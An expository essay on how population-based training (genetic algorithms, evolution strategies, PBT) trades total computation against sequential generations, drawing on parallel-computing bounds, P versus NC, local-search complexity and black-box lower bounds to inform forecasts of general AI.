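# Sequential and Parallel Computation in Population-Based Training, and What They Imply for Forecasts of General AI

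## Total computation, sequential steps and populations

Population-based training is a family of methods for improving AI systems that keep many candidate systems at once, score them, and build new candidates from the better ones. The idea comes from biological evolution. Eiben and Smith's *From Evolutionary Computation to the Evolution of Things* traces its use in problem-solving back to the invention of the computer, and its examples include an antenna that flew on NASA's ST5 spacecraft. AI researchers have since applied the idea to neural networks that play video games and to language models.

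Within one round of a population-based method, the candidates do not depend on one another, so a thousand computers can test a thousand candidates in the time one computer takes to test one. The rounds must run in sequence because each starts from the results of the round before. Extra hardware allows more candidates per round, but it shortens a long series of rounds only if larger rounds reduce the number needed. How much they do so depends on the problem and the method.

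The answer also matters for forecasts of general AI, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work that people do. Some forecasters start from the evolution anchor, an estimate of the computation that animal nervous systems performed over evolutionary history. This estimate gives the total amount of arithmetic but not how much of it could happen at the same time.

### The evolutionary loop

Before a run can begin, someone has to choose a way of writing candidates down as data and a way of measuring how good they are. For a neural network that controls a walking robot, the data could be the list of numbers that set the strengths of the network's connections, and the measure could be the distance that the robot covers in a simulated minute. The score is the candidate's fitness, and one run to obtain it is an evaluation. The survey *Evolutionary Computing* sets out the loop that follows, which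 goes roughly like this:

1. The program fills the first population with random candidates and evaluates all of them.
2. It selects parents, with a preference for high fitness. Selection can be strict or partly random, and in the random versions even weak candidates usually keep some chance.
3. It creates offspring from the parents, either by small random changes to one parent (mutation) or by mixing the data of two or more (recombination).
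4. It evaluates the offspring.
5. It puts some of the offspring in the place of older candidates and goes back to step 2, until the time runs out or the fitness is good enough.

A generation is one pass through creating, scoring and selecting candidates. The number of candidates scored in a generation is the population size, usually written λ. Scoring normally takes nearly all the computing time, and the program can score candidates in parallel. At least in the simple version of the loop, selection has to wait for the scores because it compares them.

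Three members of the family matter most for what follows. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of separate candidates and produces the next one by mutation and recombination. An evolution strategy, in the form now common in AI, keeps a single list of parameters. It makes many copies of the list, adds different random noise to each, scores them, and shifts the original list by an average of the noise, weighted toward the higher-scoring copies. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017), a paper from the AI company DeepMind, introduced the third method, and the abbreviation PBT refers only to this algorithm. It trains networks side by side by ordinary gradient descent (repeated small corrections that reduce error), and occasionally replaces a poor network with a copy of a good one and alters the copied training settings.

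Population sizes vary enormously. Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026), in *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, ran eight language models at a time, each on four graphics processors for 66 to 90 hours. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, used an evolution strategy with more than a million members, each a slightly perturbed copy of one model.

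### Total work and sequential depth

Computer scientists describe a parallel computation with two numbers. Total work, W, is the number of operations it performs, whether in sequence or in parallel. Sequential depth, D, which textbooks often call "span", is the length of the longest chain of operations in which each needs the result of the one before. Princeton University's *Scheduling Parallel Computations* explains depth as the time the computation would take on a machine with infinitely many processors and no delay in assigning tasks.

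Kuhn (2019), in *Parallel Algorithms*, draws a small computation as a graph, with a dot for each operation and an arrow wherever one operation feeds another. The computation has 11 operations, and the longest chain has 5. If each operation takes one unit of time, one processor needs 11 units. Any number of processors needs at least 5, so the greatest possible speed-up (time on one processor divided by time on many) is 11/5, or 2.2. In general, a computation with W operations and a longest chain of D operations takes at least W/p units of time on p processors, and at least D units however many processors are used.

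Those are lower limits. An upper limit comes from a lemma that the mathematician Richard Brent published in 1974. Brent, in *The Parallel Evaluation of General Arithmetic Expressions*, proved that p processors can always finish in a time T with

T ≤ D + (W − D)/p.

To prove the bound, suppose the computation takes D steps with unlimited processors, and let sᵢ be the number of operations in step i, so that the sᵢ add up to W. With only p processors, step i takes sᵢ/p units of time, rounded up to a whole number. Rounding up adds at most 1 − 1/p to each step, so the total time is at most W/p + D(1 − 1/p), which equals D + (W − D)/p. For Kuhn's graph and two processors, the bound is 5 + 6/2 = 8.

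The bound is never more than twice the best possible time, because neither D nor W/p can exceed it. Doubling the processors nearly halves the time while p is well below W/D, where the work term dominates, but barely reduces it once p is well above W/D, where depth dominates. Brent assumed that every operation takes one unit of time and ignored the time for fetching data and passing messages, so real machines do somewhat worse.

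### Amdahl's law and Gustafson's reply

An older argument reaches a similar limit from the habits of real programs. Amdahl (1967), then an engineer at IBM, observed that about 40% of the instructions in everyday computing went on "housekeeping", the management of data, and that this part looked sequential. A special-purpose machine might halve the share, he thought, but hardly cut it to a third. That alone would hold any parallel computer to five to seven times the sequential rate. His paper has no equations. The formula that now carries his name came later: if a share s of the running time on one processor is strictly sequential, then

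speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/p).

As p grows, the speed-up approaches 1/s, so a sequential share of 5% limits it to 20. A hundred processors give a speed-up of 16.8, and a thousand give 19.6.

Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, answered with results from a 1,024-processor machine at Sandia National Laboratories. Three physics programs had sequential shares of 0.4 to 0.8%, for which Amdahl's formula allows speed-ups of roughly 110 to 200. Gustafson's group reported speed-ups of 1,021, 1,020 and 1,016 on problems that grew with the number of processors. He pointed out that people use a bigger computer to solve a bigger problem, with a finer grid or more variables, while the time they are willing to wait stays constant. The sequential part hardly grows with the problem, so its share shrinks. If s′ is the sequential share measured on the parallel machine, the scaled speed-up on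 p processors is p + (1 − p)s′. For s′ = 5% and 1,024 processors, this is about 973.

Amdahl's and Gustafson's formulas are consistent because Amdahl's gives the time to finish a fixed task, while Gustafson's gives the amount of work that fits into a fixed time. In population-based training, Gustafson's approach means enlarging the population. This keeps every processor busy and produces an excellent scaled speed-up, but a run of 1,000 generations must still complete them in sequence. Whether the larger population finds a better solution, or finds it in fewer generations, depends on the search process, which neither formula describes.

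### The wall-clock time of a run

Wall-clock time is the time that passes in the world while a computation runs. For a population-based run it follows from a few quantities. Let G be the number of generations, t the time of one evaluation, and c the time each generation spends on selection and communication. If each of p processors handles one candidate at a time, they get through λ candidates in ⌈λ/p⌉ waves, where the brackets mean rounding up. A wave takes t. The next generation cannot begin until the last wave and the selection are over, so

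T = G × (⌈λ/p⌉ × t + c).

This is Brent's bound in a different form. If selection and communication count as sequential, the work W is G(λt + c) and the depth D is G(t + c), and by the same rounding argument T is at most D + (W − D)/p.

A run of 1,000 generations with a population of 10,000 contains ten million evaluations. This example assumes that each evaluation takes 60 seconds and leaves out c for now.

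| Machines | Waves per generation | Wall-clock time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 19 years |
| 100 | 100 | 69 days |
| 1,000 | 10 | 6.9 days |
| 5,000 | 2 | 33.3 hours |
| 9,999 | 2 | 33.3 hours |
| 10,000 | 1 | 16.7 hours |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 16.7 hours |

Using 10,000 machines shortens the run from 19 years to 16.7 hours. Adding another 990,000 does not shorten it further unless a larger population lowers the number of generations or several machines can share one evaluation. A run on 9,999 machines is no faster than one on 5,000, because both need two rounds of evaluations per generation. Eiben and Smith call evolution "a slow learner" and expect parallel hardware to fit more and more generations into an acceptable time. For this run, that holds up to 10,000 machines, after which only faster machines add generations.

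The term c can grow with the number of processors. *On the Scalability of Parallel Genetic Algorithms* (Cantú-Paz and Goldberg, 1999) analyzes the case where one master computer contacts the others in turn. If each contact takes a time m, a generation takes about λt/p + (p − 1)m. Adding processors reduces the first term and increases the second, and the sum is smallest at p = √(λt/m). If each contact takes a tenth of a second, the run above is fastest on about 2,450 machines, where it takes 5.7 days. On 10,000 machines it would take over 12 days.

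In *The Master-Slave Architecture for Evolutionary Computations Revisited* (2003), Gagné, Parizeau and Dubreuil gave a fuller version of the wall-clock formula, with separate terms for transmission, connection delays and machines that fail mid-run. They calculated that, for half a million candidates that each take one second to evaluate, 7,000 computers on an ordinary office network would still reach about half the ideal speed-up. With that many computers, sending the candidates out takes about as long as evaluating them.

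Evolution strategies largely avoid the problem. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, gave all their processors the same random seeds, so each could reconstruct the noise the others had used. The processors then only had to exchange scores, one number each. Even with 1,440 processors, combining the results took a small fraction of the running time.

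Using a single value of t is also a simplification, because evaluations can differ in length. In the experiments of Salimans and colleagues, each evaluation was an episode of a game or simulation. Some episodes ran much longer than others, leaving the processors that had finished idle. The researchers therefore capped episode length. A cap at twice the average keeps the processors at least half busy in the worst case. PBT avoids the waiting because each network is compared with the latest scores of the others whenever it is ready. Each network must still go through its own training steps in sequence, and Jaderberg and colleagues say that training the whole population takes no more wall-clock time than a single training run.

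On fixed hardware, the formula implies a trade-off between population size and the number of generations. *The Effects of Population Size on the Performance of BEAGLE* (2026) reports runs of genetic programming, in which the candidates are small programs or formulas, on graphics processors with a limit of 15 minutes. Increasing the population tenfold cut the number of generations to a tenth, and runs with 100 million candidates completed six to nine generations. This relationship did not hold at a population of 100, where runs evaluated 80% fewer candidates in the same 15 minutes. That would be expected if so small a population leaves much of the processor idle and incurs the fixed overhead c far more often.

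### What the formula leaves open

The formula treats G and λ as independent choices, but in a real search the number of generations needed depends on the population size, so we first need to know how far a larger λ can reduce G. Suppose that one mutation in a thousand is an improvement. Testing mutants one by one takes a thousand attempts on average, while a single generation of a thousand has a 63% chance of containing the improvement, so here a large population works nearly as well as many sequential attempts. Now suppose that the goal takes ten such improvements, each useful only on top of the last. The chance that a mutant has all ten at once is one in 10³⁰, so no realistic population will contain one. Lässig and Sudholt (2018), in *Adaptive Population Models for Offspring Populations and Parallel Evolutionary Algorithms*, therefore count both generations and evaluations, and look for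 population sizes that reduce the number of generations without inflating the number of evaluations.

Ordinary neural-network training has the same structure, with the amount of data per training step in place of λ. Shallue, Lee and colleagues (2019) found in *Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training* that as the data per step increased, the number of steps needed at first fell in proportion, then fell more slowly, and eventually stopped falling. They studied gradient descent, and evolutionary methods could saturate earlier or later.

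With a processor for every candidate and a negligible c, halving t halves the run, to 8.3 hours in the example. But extra processors can reduce t only so far, because an evaluation is itself a computation with its own work and depth. If it simulates a minute of walking, each instant of the simulation depends on the one before. A physical robot would need the full minute however many computers were available.

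Forecasts that count only FLOP include the total work, W, but not the number of sequential steps, D. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, and is the usual unit of total work in AI. A population of 10,000 run for 1,000 generations and a population of 100 run for 100,000 generations both require ten million evaluations, so they use the same FLOP if each evaluation takes the same amount of computation. If each evaluation takes one minute and machines are unlimited, the first run takes 16.7 hours and the second takes 69 days.

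## Which computations resist being split up

The sequential depth of a computation depends partly on the method used, and another method for the same problem may be far shallower. A long chain of steps is unavoidable only if every method that uses a feasible amount of computing resources has one. Complexity theorists, who classify problems by the resources needed to solve them, have worked on this since the 1970s.

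Adding eight numbers one after another, for example, takes a chain of seven additions. Adding them in pairs also takes seven additions but only three rounds, with four additions in the first, two in the second and one in the third. In general, adding n numbers in pairs takes n − 1 additions and log₂ n rounds, rounded up, which makes 10 rounds for 1,024 numbers and 20 for a million. Even a list of running totals, where each entry seems to need the one before it, can be computed in a number of rounds proportional to log n. *Parallel Edge Ranking of Trees* (2026) draws on this standard result.

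### P, NC and P-completeness

*Lower Bounds for the Distributed Computation of Degeneracy and k-Core* (2026) defines P as the class of yes-or-no problems that one processor can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is at most some fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³. It defines NC as the class of problems that a polynomial number of processors with a shared memory can solve in polylogarithmic time, meaning at most some fixed power of log n. Every problem in NC is also in P, because one processor can do the work of all the processors in turn and still finish in polynomial time. Addition is in NC when it is posed as a yes-or-no problem about one digit of the total.

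A cellular automaton seems harder to speed up. It is a row of cells, each holding 0 or 1, that all change together in discrete steps. In Rule 110, a 0 becomes 1 if its right-hand neighbour is 1, and a 1 becomes 0 only if both its neighbours are 1. Suppose we want the state of one cell after T steps. We can update all the cells in parallel within a step, but each step depends on the result of the previous one, so the obvious method has a depth of T.

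Some automata can be run many steps ahead without computing every step in between. In Rule 90, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours is 1. Most of the influences cancel, so a cell's state after two steps depends only on the cells two places away, after four steps only on the cells four places away, and so on for every power of two. Since 1,000 is 512 + 256 + 128 + 64 + 32 + 8, the state after 1,000 steps can be computed in six jumps of those lengths.

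Nobody has found anything similar for Rule 110. A table can store the results of several steps, because a cell's state k steps ahead depends on only 2k + 1 cells now. A table for ten steps has 2²¹ entries, about two million, and cuts the depth to a tenth, but a table for 100 steps would need more than 10⁶⁰ entries.

The main reason to think that no good shortcut exists comes from the circuit value problem, which is to find the output of a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates given the values of its inputs. The obvious method works through the gates in order. Richard Ladner proved in 1975 that this problem is P-complete, which means that it is in P and every other problem in P can be translated into it by a procedure that itself runs quickly in parallel. The translation unrolls a computation into a circuit with one layer of gates for each step, so that evaluating the circuit reproduces the computation.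 If the circuit value problem were in NC, every problem in P would be too, and the two classes would be the same.

Turlough Neary and Damien Woods proved in 2006 that predicting Rule 110 is also P-complete. *The Two-Dimensional Majority Rule is P-Complete* (2026) shows the same for a grid where each cell adopts the majority state around it.

Parallel processors can still greatly speed up some P-complete problems, such as simulating Rule 110. A million processors can update a row of a million cells 1,000 times in 1,000 steps, where one processor would need a billion. But if P ≠ NC, no polynomial number of processors can reduce the number of steps to a power of the logarithm of the input size in every case.

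### The status of P versus NC

Most complexity theorists believe that P ≠ NC, but as of early December 2026 nobody had proved it. The direct route would be to show that some problem in P needs more than a polynomial number of gates in any circuit of polylogarithmic depth. Known bounds are much weaker. According to *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* (2026), as of October 2026 nobody had shown that any explicit function needs more than a constant times n gates in circuits of logarithmic depth. An OpenAI paper of November 24 contains such a bound for general circuits, which is that detecting a duplicate in a list takes at least n(log n)ᵃ gates for some positive constant a. Or Zamir and Ryan Williams noticed the result inside a long proof about matrix multiplication, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*. This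 bound is only slightly more than linear, while a proof of P ≠ NC by the direct route needs a bound that exceeds every polynomial.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis, a trusted conjecture, was refuted in October 2026, as Lance Fortnow reported in "The Exponential Time Refutation" (*Computational Complexity* blog, 2026). But it concerned the total number of steps needed to solve a logic problem that probably lies outside P, while P versus NC concerns the depth of problems that one processor can solve in polynomial time.

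OpenAI and Anthropic also proved VP ≠ VNP, the algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, in November. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that Scott Aaronson wrote in response that a proof of P ≠ NP may not be far off. Such a proof would still leave P versus NC open. The matching question about depth in the algebraic setting was answered in 1983, when Leslie Valiant and three colleagues proved that every computation in VP has an equivalent with depth of order (log n)².

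### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) applied this theory to machine learning in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*. They call a problem parallel if it lies in NC, which they write as TC, and inherently serial otherwise. They hypothesize that for progress on many important tasks, including reasoning, decision-making and modelling dynamic systems, more parallel computation is not enough without longer chains of computation. They assume throughout that P ≠ NC.

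The proposed examples are cellular automata, many-body mechanics, sequential decisions and mathematical questions. The case for mechanics rests on a 1982 construction by Edward Fredkin and Tommaso Toffoli, which showed that billiard balls bouncing off walls and one another can imitate any computer. A fast parallel method for predicting every such system would therefore also run any program quickly in parallel.

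Liu and colleagues proved a new theorem about sequential decisions. An agent chooses between a circuit of alternating AND and OR gates and a plain chain of gates of known length, then picks gates from the one it chose. If every gate it picked outputs 1, its reward is the depth of the deepest. To choose well, the agent must estimate how deep the 1s reach in the circuit, and Lefteris Kirousis and Paul Spirakis proved in 1988 that estimating this to within any constant factor is P-complete. So if P ≠ NC, every fast parallel decision rule does arbitrarily badly in some of these environments. The theorem is unusual and useful because it covers approximate answers as well as exact ones, but Liu and colleagues designed the environments for the proof.

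The case that mathematical questions resist being split up is weaker. Liu and colleagues note that a school word problem resembles a graph of arithmetic operations that feed into one another, and that evaluating such graphs is P-complete in general. But Brent also proved in his 1974 paper that an arithmetic expression with n terms, however deeply nested, can be evaluated in about 4 log₂ n steps with enough processors. A long chain of dependent operations is therefore weak evidence that a problem needs many sequential steps. Liu and colleagues also cite experiments by Pranjal Aggarwal and Sean Welleck, in which one long chain of reasoning beat a majority vote among shorter ones using the same total amount of text. These experiments tested particular language models and ways of combining their answers, so they don't establish that the problems themselves resist being split up.

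Diffusion models perform a shallow computation, although the process looks sequential. They generate an image or a text by starting from random noise and removing it over many steps. Liu and colleagues proved that, if the denoising network has constant depth, the model can solve only problems that constant-depth circuits can solve, even with infinitely many steps.

The proof starts from a known bound on the distance between the model's output distribution and the target distribution after T steps. Apart from logarithmic factors and the network's own error, this distance is at most proportional to d/T, where d is the number of dimensions in which the solutions vary. If d stays fixed as the problems grow, a fixed number of steps gives the right answer more than half the time. It is then possible to run many copies in parallel with different random seeds and take the majority answer. Some choice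 of seeds makes that answer correct on every input of a given length, and the result is a wide circuit of constant depth.

The theorem does not apply if d grows quickly with the size of the problem, or if the network is poor at denoising. The theorem also proves that good seeds exist without giving a fast way to find them. Liu and colleagues report that, in practice, image generation stops improving at around 300 steps, and that one language model did about as well with 32 steps as with 1,024.

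### From running a model to training one

Nearly all of this concerns trained models with fixed parameters. Liu and colleagues write that they could neither find nor prove any theorems about the depth of training. Training a model and running it can have very different depths. In their example, a language model with 96 layers processes a training text of 32,768 tokens (short pieces of words) in 96 sequential steps, because it already has the whole text. It must write a text of that length one token at a time, which takes about 3.1 million sequential steps.

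Part of the argument applies directly to population-based methods, because each evaluation runs a candidate and the depth of that run limits how short t can be. Liu and colleagues similarly argue that finding a good policy is inherently serial, since an unbiased estimate of its reward requires playing out the episode step by step. They add that playing many episodes at once reduces the noise in the estimate and can speed up convergence. *Recurrence-Complete Frame-based Action Models* (2025) describes a similar slowdown in ordinary training, where each training step is slow on current hardware if the model must process its input in sequence. None of this gives a lower bound on the number of generations G.

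The theory of P and NC is also a poor fit for training as a whole. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved in the late 1980s that finding weights that fit a set of examples is NP-complete even for a network of three nodes, so in the worst case the problem is probably not in P. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that for problems this hard, the exponential total work matters more than depth.

The depth of a finished system is weak evidence about the depth of the search that found it. Liu and colleagues point out that a long sequential learning process may discover a policy that can then be compressed into a fast one. The seeds in the diffusion proof are similar, because a shallow solution exists but finding it may take exponential time.

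At least one theorem establishes a sequential limit on training. It concerns boosting, which builds an accurate classifier out of many weak ones, each trained with more emphasis on the examples that earlier ones got wrong. Philip Long and Rocco Servedio proved in 2011 that training many weak classifiers in parallel within each stage does not, in the worst case, reduce the number of successive stages by even one. Their proof treats the procedure that trains the weak classifiers as a black box, much as an evolutionary method treats its fitness measure. The result shows that sequential limits on learning can be proved without settling P versus NC, though it does not cover evolution.

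### Replaying a history and finding an outcome

The starting population, the fitness measure and the random numbers together determine everything that happens in an evolutionary run. Even so, working out exactly which candidates are present after 1,000 generations is, in general, as hard to parallelise as any problem in P. Predicting the cellular automaton Rule 110 is known to be that hard, and an evolutionary run can reproduce it if each candidate is a row of cells and the rule for making offspring is one step of the automaton. A method for skipping generations in every possible run would therefore also skip steps of Rule 110. Real runs are less contrived, but nobody has a general shortcut for them either.

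People who use evolution to build something usually have an easier task, because they want any candidate that scores well enough, whether or not a particular run would have produced it. Suppose the candidates are strings of 100 bits and fitness is the number of 1s. A search that keeps one string and tries one random mutant per generation typically needs about a thousand generations. Another method scores the starting string and the 100 strings that differ from it by one bit, then makes every change that raised the score. It reaches the best string after a single round of 101 evaluations, without reproducing the steps of the first search.

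The shortcut works because each bit adds to the score separately. It would fail if each improvement depended on the one before it, because the first round would reveal only the first improvement.

With enough processors, any search through strings of n bits can finish in one generation, by testing all 2ⁿ strings at once and comparing the scores in n rounds. So a search for an outcome never strictly requires many generations. But for 300 bits there are about 10⁹⁰ strings to test, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The important question is therefore how much total work a search adds by using fewer generations.

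Guessing does not make replaying a history practical to parallelize. Given a complete record of a run, processors could check all the generations at the same time, with one group assigned to each generation. One could therefore guess whole histories and check them this way, but the expected number of guesses grows exponentially with the length of the history, as Liu and colleagues note for sequences of decisions.

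### Local search

Even finding an outcome can be inherently sequential. The clearest results concern local search, in which a program holds one candidate and repeatedly replaces it with a better neighbour, a candidate that differs from it by a small change. The program stops at a local optimum, where no neighbour is better. Evolution with small mutations and strict selection works in much the same way.

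In 1988 David Johnson, Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis defined PLS ("polynomial local search"), the class of problems where the goal is to find any local optimum and one processor can score a candidate and look for a better neighbour in polynomial time. PLS-complete problems are at least as hard as every other problem in the class, and nobody has found a polynomial-time method for any of them.

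One example is the problem of dividing a network's nodes into two groups so that moving any single node to the other group cannot increase the total weight of the links between the groups. Alejandro Schäffer and Yannakakis proved in 1991 that this problem is PLS-complete. For some networks and starting points, every sequence of improving moves that reaches such a division is exponentially long.

If all links have the same weight, each move adds at least one link between the groups, so the number of moves cannot exceed the number of links and one processor can finish quickly. Schäffer and Yannakakis proved that finding a local optimum in this case is P-complete. So if P ≠ NC, no method with a polynomial number of processors, whether or not it searches move by move, finds even one local optimum in polylogarithmic time on every network.

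With weighted links, determining which local optimum a particular local search would reach from a given start is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems that a computer with a polynomial amount of memory can solve. Finding any local optimum is almost certainly easier. Johnson, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis showed that this second problem cannot be NP-hard unless another widely held conjecture, NP ≠ coNP, is false.

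Artem Kaznatcheev applied these ideas to biology in 2019. He showed that finding a local fitness peak can be PLS-complete in a standard model where genes affect one another's contribution to fitness. A population could therefore keep improving for an infeasibly long time without reaching a peak.

Sometimes a small change in method removes the difficulty. In 1994, Jeffrey Horn, David Goldberg and Kalyanmoy Deb constructed a problem in which the improving candidates form one winding path. For strings of 101 bits, the path has about 3 × 2⁵⁰ (three quadrillion) points, and a search that flips one bit at a time must follow it from wherever the search starts. Günter Rudolph proved in 1996 that a search whose mutations sometimes flip several bits can jump between distant stretches of the path. For strings of n bits, this search needs on average at most on the order of n³ attempts, or about a million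 for 101 bits.

P-completeness and PLS-completeness also describe only the hardest instances. Liu and colleagues accept that a parallel method may handle most cases in practice, or give a good enough approximate answer. For the network problem with weighted links, Michael Etscheid and Heiko Röglin proved in 2014 that adding a little random noise to the weights removes the exponentially long searches. The expected number of moves falls to at most n raised to a multiple of log n, which is only slightly worse than polynomial.

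The classes also describe how the resources needed grow as n increases without limit, which may reveal little about problems of practical size. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is an extreme example. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) calculates that algorithms of the type Anthropic used offer no advantage on general 3-SAT problems with fewer than about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables.

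## How few generations mutation and selection can manage

Theorists have proved limits on evolutionary search that don't rely on unproven conjectures and that give numbers for problems of practical size. These limits count only evaluations, which suits evolutionary methods because they usually treat the fitness measure as a black box that returns only a score. The black-box complexity of a family of problems is the average number of evaluations that the best possible algorithm needs on the hardest problem in the family.

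This measure can differ greatly from ordinary computational difficulty. Doerr (2018), in *Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics*, gives the example of finding the largest group of nodes in a network that are all linked to one another. The problem is NP-hard, but an algorithm can test each possible link with one evaluation. It can then compute the answer without further evaluations, however long that takes, and submit it as its last candidate. For 1,000 nodes this takes 499,501 evaluations. A small number of evaluations therefore does not guarantee a practical method, though a lower bound on evaluations holds however much computing happens between them.

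Much of the theory uses two simple test problems. In both, each candidate is a string of n bits that is scored against a hidden target string. The OneMax score is the number of positions where the candidate matches the target. The LeadingOnes score is the number of matches before the first mismatch. If the target is all 1s, the string 11011110 scores 6 on OneMax and 2 on LeadingOnes.

### A limit for all mutation-only methods

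*Unbiased black-box complexity of parallel search* (Badkobeh, Lehre and Sudholt, 2014) extended black-box complexity to search in generations. In its model, an algorithm scores λ candidates per generation and makes each new candidate by flipping some bits of one earlier candidate. Theorists call such a method "unary", because each candidate has one parent, and "unbiased" if it treats all positions and both bit values alike. The algorithm may store every candidate it has scored, choose any of them as a parent and flip any number of bits, but it cannot use a score until the next generation. The model covers most methods that search bit strings by mutation and selection, whatever their selection rule.

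Badkobeh and colleagues proved that, on any problem with a single best string, every algorithm of this kind needs on average at least on the order of

λn/ln λ + n log n

evaluations. Dividing by λ gives the number of generations, which is at least on the order of

n/ln λ + (n log n)/λ.

For very small λ, the theorem uses 1 in place of ln λ.

The n log n term comes from the last few wrong bits. A mutation that flips one random bit hits a particular wrong bit with probability 1/n, so it takes about n ln n attempts to hit all of them, just as a collector needs about n ln n random cards to complete a set of n. Flipping several bits at once does not help much at this stage, because it nearly always breaks more correct bits than it fixes wrong ones. The attempts can run in parallel, so this term is divided by λ.

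The other term arises because a single mutation rarely gains much. A mutation that flips r bits gains z only if (r + z)/2 of the flipped bits were wrong, which is unlikely when most bits are already right. Lehre and Sudholt (2019), in *Parallel Black-Box Complexity with Tail Bounds*, show that once at most a sixteenth of the bits are wrong, the probability of gaining exactly z bits is at most 2^(−z/2), whatever the value of r. Among λ mutants, the probability that at least one gains z bits is then at most a constant times λ × 2^(−z/2). This becomes small once z is well above 2 log₂ λ, which is about 20 for a thousand mutants, 40 for a million and 60 for a billion. The best mutant of a generation therefore gains on the order of log λ bits on average. With n/16 bits still to correct, the search needs at least on the order of n/log λ further generations. The full proof also covers algorithms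 that approach the exact opposite of the target and then flip every bit.

### A string of a million bits

The table uses n = 1,000,000 and leaves out constant factors for now. The number of generations is n ln n in the first row and n/ln λ + (n ln n)/λ in the others.

| Candidates per generation (λ) | Generations | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 million | 14 million |
| 55 | 500,000 | 28 million |
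| 1,000 | 160,000 | 160 million |
| 1 million | 72,000 | 72 billion |
| 1 billion | 48,000 | 48 trillion |

The first row is close to the exact answer for OneMax. According to Doerr, the best one-at-a-time method of this kind needs about n ln n − 0.26n evaluations, or 13.6 million.

Up to a λ of roughly 55, where the two terms are equal, adding candidates to each generation shortens the run almost in proportion and at most doubles the total number of evaluations. Beyond that point the n/ln λ term dominates, and halving the number of generations requires squaring λ. Raising λ from a thousand to a million cuts the number of generations by a little more than half but multiplies the evaluations by about 450.

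The true constants could shift these figures considerably. For a million bits and a million candidates, the explicit constants in Lehre and Sudholt put the minimum number of generations for OneMax between 1,200 and 414,000. A rough calculation gives about 60,000, so the table's figure of 72,000 is about right for this case. The calculation uses the best number of flips at each distance from the target and adds up the generations. For example, when a tenth of the bits are wrong, a mutation that flips six bits has a one-in-a-million chance of hitting six wrong ones, and the best of a million such mutants gains about five bits on average. Nearly half of the 60,000 generations are spent correcting the last 100,000 wrong bits.

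Lehre and Sudholt also describe an algorithm that achieves the limit for OneMax up to a constant factor. It keeps one string, makes λ mutants of it, and moves to the best mutant unless that is worse than the parent. This much is the standard method that theorists call the (1+λ) evolutionary algorithm. The improvement is in the mutation rate. If i bits are wrong, the algorithm flips each bit with probability

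ln λ / (n ln(en/i)),

or 1/n if that is larger, where e is about 2.718. With a million bits and a million mutants, it flips about eight bits per mutant when half the bits are wrong and about four when a tenth are. The usual fixed rate of 1/n flips one bit on average and, for large λ, needs more generations by a factor of order ln ln λ. Benjamin Doerr and three colleagues later found a rule that adjusts the rate during the run and does as well without knowing i.

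### Diminishing returns to selection

Other processes that pick the best of many random variations have similar diminishing returns. Suppose the fitness of a parent's offspring follows a normal distribution. On average, the best of a thousand offspring lies 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, the best of a million 4.9 and the best of a billion 6.1. For large N, the best of N lies roughly √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the mean.

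This grows even more slowly than the ln λ in the OneMax bound. The difference arises because an algorithm with more mutants can afford larger mutations. While many bits are still wrong, flipping r of them lowers the score on average by an amount proportional to r, say ar, and spreads the scores with a standard deviation proportional to √r, say b√r. The best of λ mutants then gains about

b√r × √(2 ln λ) − ar.

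The gain is largest when the mutation size r is b² ln λ/(2a²), and it then equals b² ln λ/(2a). The best mutation size and the largest gain are therefore both proportional to ln λ.

Animal and plant breeders use the breeder's equation, R = h²S. Here S is the amount by which the selected parents exceed the population average, and R is the amount by which their offspring exceed it. The heritability, h², is the share of the variation that parents reliably pass on. Suppose h² is 0.5 and a breeder could use only the best individual as a parent. Choosing it from a thousand would improve the next generation by 1.6 standard deviations, from a million by 2.4 and from a billion by 3.0. If the variation stayed the same, an improvement of 30 standard deviations would take about 19, 13 or 10 generations. Noisy scores slow an evolutionary algorithm in the same way that low heritability slows breeding,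 because the top candidate's score is partly luck.

Keeping many parents also brings only logarithmic returns, at least in the model analysed in *Runtime Analysis of the (μ + 1)-ES in a Homogenous Progress Model* (Lengler and Ravi, 2026). Esteban Real proposed the model after working on tuning machine-learning systems. Each mutation changes fitness by a normally distributed amount that is negative on average and does not depend on the parent's fitness. The algorithm keeps μ individuals, and at each step it adds a mutated copy of a random one and discards the worst. Lengler and Ravi proved that, if μ is not too large, μ evaluations with μ individuals yield as much progress as ln μ evaluations with one individual, up to a factor of order log log μ.

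The i-th fittest individual produces a new record only about 1/i as often as the fittest does. A population of μ individuals therefore produces records about ln μ times as often as its fittest member alone, since 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/μ is about ln μ. The algorithm creates one candidate at a time, so this result applies to how efficiently it uses evaluations, not to wall-clock time. Without noise, the most efficient population in the model is a single individual. In experiments with noisy scores, Lengler and Ravi found that an intermediate size could be best.

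Asexual populations in nature face a related limit. Each organism inherits all its genes from one parent, so two beneficial mutations that arise in different individuals cannot combine in one descendant. The two lineages compete, and when one displaces the other, the population loses the displaced lineage's mutation. Geneticists call this clonal interference. In a small population, beneficial mutations are so rare that each one usually spreads or dies out before the next appears, so doubling the population doubles the rate of adaptation. In a large population, many beneficial mutations spread at the same time, and most are lost to competition.

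Michael Desai and Daniel Fisher derived a formula for the large-population case in 2007. If N is the population size, s the advantage that each beneficial mutation gives, and U the rate at which such mutations arise per birth, average fitness rises in each generation by about

s² × (2 ln(Ns) − ln(s/U)) / (ln(s/U))².

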